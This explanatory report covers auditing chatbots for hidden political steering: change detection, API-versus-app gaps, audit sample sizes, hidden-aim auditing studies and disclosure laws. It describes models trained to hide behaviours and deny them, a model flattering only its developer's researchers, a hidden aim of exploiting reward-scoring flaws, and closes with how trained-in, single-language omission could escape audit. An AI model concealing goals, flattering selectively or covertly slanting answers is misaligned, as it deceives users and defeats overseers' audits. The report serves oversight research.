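Comparing a model's outputs from different dates works well for detecting that something has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that collects large samples of a model's text at different times and tests statistically whether they came from the same model. It can also detect subtle instructions added to the prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs only the model's answers.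 It searches for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter how often each one appears.

These methods don't show what changed or why, and companies update their models for many harmless reasons. They would be most useful alongside a complete, dated record of prompts and model versions. If the answers changed on a day with no entry, outsiders would know that the company had left something out.

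Many audits use the API because it is cheaper and easier to control than an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether API results also apply to the apps. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the apps, within seconds of each other. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the app.

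The researchers then added system prompts circulated online, which should have made the API behave more like the app. This reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five models they could test. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore which version did better, so opposite gaps don't cancel out.) The circulated prompts may have been incomplete, and the companies may have run slightly different models in the app.

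Running a company's published prompt through the API and comparing the answers with the app's is a weak test for secret steering, because ordinary product differences can also cause a mismatch. These differences can be large in matters of safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

### How many questions does an audit need?

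Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot misinforms people about Arland and Belmark more often than the old one. The old version actually gives false answers to 5 percent of questions, and the new one to 10 percent. If the auditor asks each version 100 questions, they should expect about 5 and 10 false answers, but they could easily get 7 from each by chance.

With n questions per version, luck typically shifts the measured difference by one standard error:

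√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / n) = √(0.1375 / n)

The auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the versions are equally accurate, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference of this size. The real difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. Solving 0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.1375 / n) gives an n of about 430, so the auditor needs about 860 answers in total. The number rises quickly if the scoring is imperfect or the difference is small:

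| False answers, old and new version | Scoring | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | Perfect | About 430 |
| 5% and 10% | Mislabels one answer in 20 | About 800 |
| 5% and 6% | Perfect | About 8,100 |

The calculation assumes that, for each version, the auditor picks different questions at random from all those that matter and asks each one once. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce the number needed, because a hard question would affect both.

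Asking a few questions many times is a poor substitute for asking many different questions. In the apps that Wang and colleagues tested, two attempts at the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time on average. If a chatbot has a 10 percent error rate and its attempts match in this way 95 percent of the time, asking it 100 questions ten times each measures that rate about as precisely as asking it 133 different questions once.

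By this standard, the early audits of Russian propaganda, which covered 13 or 15 topics, were far too small to detect such a difference, while Greene and Shapiro's 6,000 questions were plenty. But even a large audit can miss narrow steering. If an instruction affects one question in 1,000, a random sample of 6,000 will contain only about six affected questions.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Researchers can test whether people can detect steering by training a hidden aim into a model and challenging others to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. The team that failed, like most outsiders, could only send the model messages, while the others could also examine its internals and training data.

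*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such tests repeatable. The researchers created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained all of them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

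The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. With that tool, a second model writes the openings of many texts and the suspect model continues them without the usual chat format. Developers of commercial chatbots usually don't allow this, so outsiders using the same investigator would probably succeed closer to 35.5 percent of the time. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent for the group of models that was hardest to audit.

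Through ordinary chat, the investigator also rarely detected a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A model's owner could similarly hide a political slant by having the model show it only to users in one region.

A stronger investigator than the small Claude model in these tests would probably find more. But this one was told there was something to find, and it was allowed a generous ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also think their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

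Pressing a model to confess can produce false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers gave models a prompt that forbade them to deny having a goal. An auditor read 50 answers at a time without knowing which models had hidden behaviours. It cleared an ordinary Llama model only 8 percent of the time. Usually it concluded that the model was trying to maximise users' engagement, a goal the model had made up. A journalist who published such a confession could falsely accuse a company.

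### What the law makes companies disclose

Companies now have to disclose more than they did in 2024, but most of the rules weren't written with slanted answers in mind.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Applies to models released since August 2025, and to older ones from August 2027 | A public summary of the training data |
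| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | For the most advanced models, the system prompt and intended behaviour, to EU officials |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for very large platforms and search engines | Assessments of risks, including risks to elections |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | A public summary of training datasets |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state |
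| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, to the state |
| US federal purchasing guidance | In force | Documents about a model, to agencies that buy it |

The EU's training-data summary is the most relevant to slant, because developers must name the websites that supplied the most text. But most of the copied state text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites, so an honest list could still give no sign of it. The first major amendment to the AI Act came into force in summer 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). The European Commission had proposed it mainly to delay the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring.

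The Digital Services Act covers Grok through X, which has to assess the risks of features it adds to its platform. In January 2026, mainly because of sexualised fake images, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks. The law applies less clearly to stand-alone chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold for designation, but the strictest duties apply only once the Commission formally designates a service.

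The American incident laws would cover almost no political steering. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they cover four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve catastrophic risks, deaths or injuries, and the fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer that used its model to deceive the public about an election would not have to report it. The federal purchasing guidance does address political slant, but vendors give their documents to agencies, so the public may never see them.

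These American rules may also change. In December 2025 President Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers object that disclosure would give away trade secrets, as xAI argued when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The objection is strongest for training data, because the choice and proportions of documents affect a model's quality, and competitors could copy them. It is much weaker for system prompts, which users often extract anyway and which Anthropic publishes voluntarily. An auditor bound to confidentiality could inspect any real trade secrets, much as EU officials receive system prompts under the code of practice.

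Attackers could also exploit what companies disclose. For example, the Pravda network could use a list of excluded websites to see which domains to replace. If auditors publish their questions, developers can train their models to answer them well. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing the questions only after the audit and writing new ones for the next. Critics can then still check whether the old questions were fair.

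Few people will read disclosed system prompts. AI World puts the one for Anthropic's Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, or up to 70 pages. But disclosure can still work if those few tell everyone else, as the users who found xAI's February 2025 instruction did. The New York Times also relied on the wording of xAI's old prompts to test Grok.

A better objection to making companies publish their hidden prompts is that they may train the same slant into the model instead, where it is harder to see. Training it in would at least be slower and more expensive than prompting, and more employees would have to know about it. This risk is also a reason to require disclosure about training as well as prompts.

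### What would escape notice today

Steering would be hardest to detect if the developer trained the slant into the model before its release, through example answers or rewards, instead of adding it to the system prompt. Outsiders would then have no earlier version of that model to compare it with. Limiting the slant to one subject and one language, and leaving out facts instead of inventing them, would also make it harder to detect.

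A chatbot might answer questions about the war between Arland and Belmark accurately but, in Arland's language, never mention the bombing of the airfields unless the user does. Fact-checkers would find no false statements, and auditors who tested it only in English would find nothing missing. An auditor who compared the two languages might notice the omission, but the developer could blame Arland's newspapers, which also leave out the bombing. To refute that, the auditor would need the developer's training records or an employee willing to talk.
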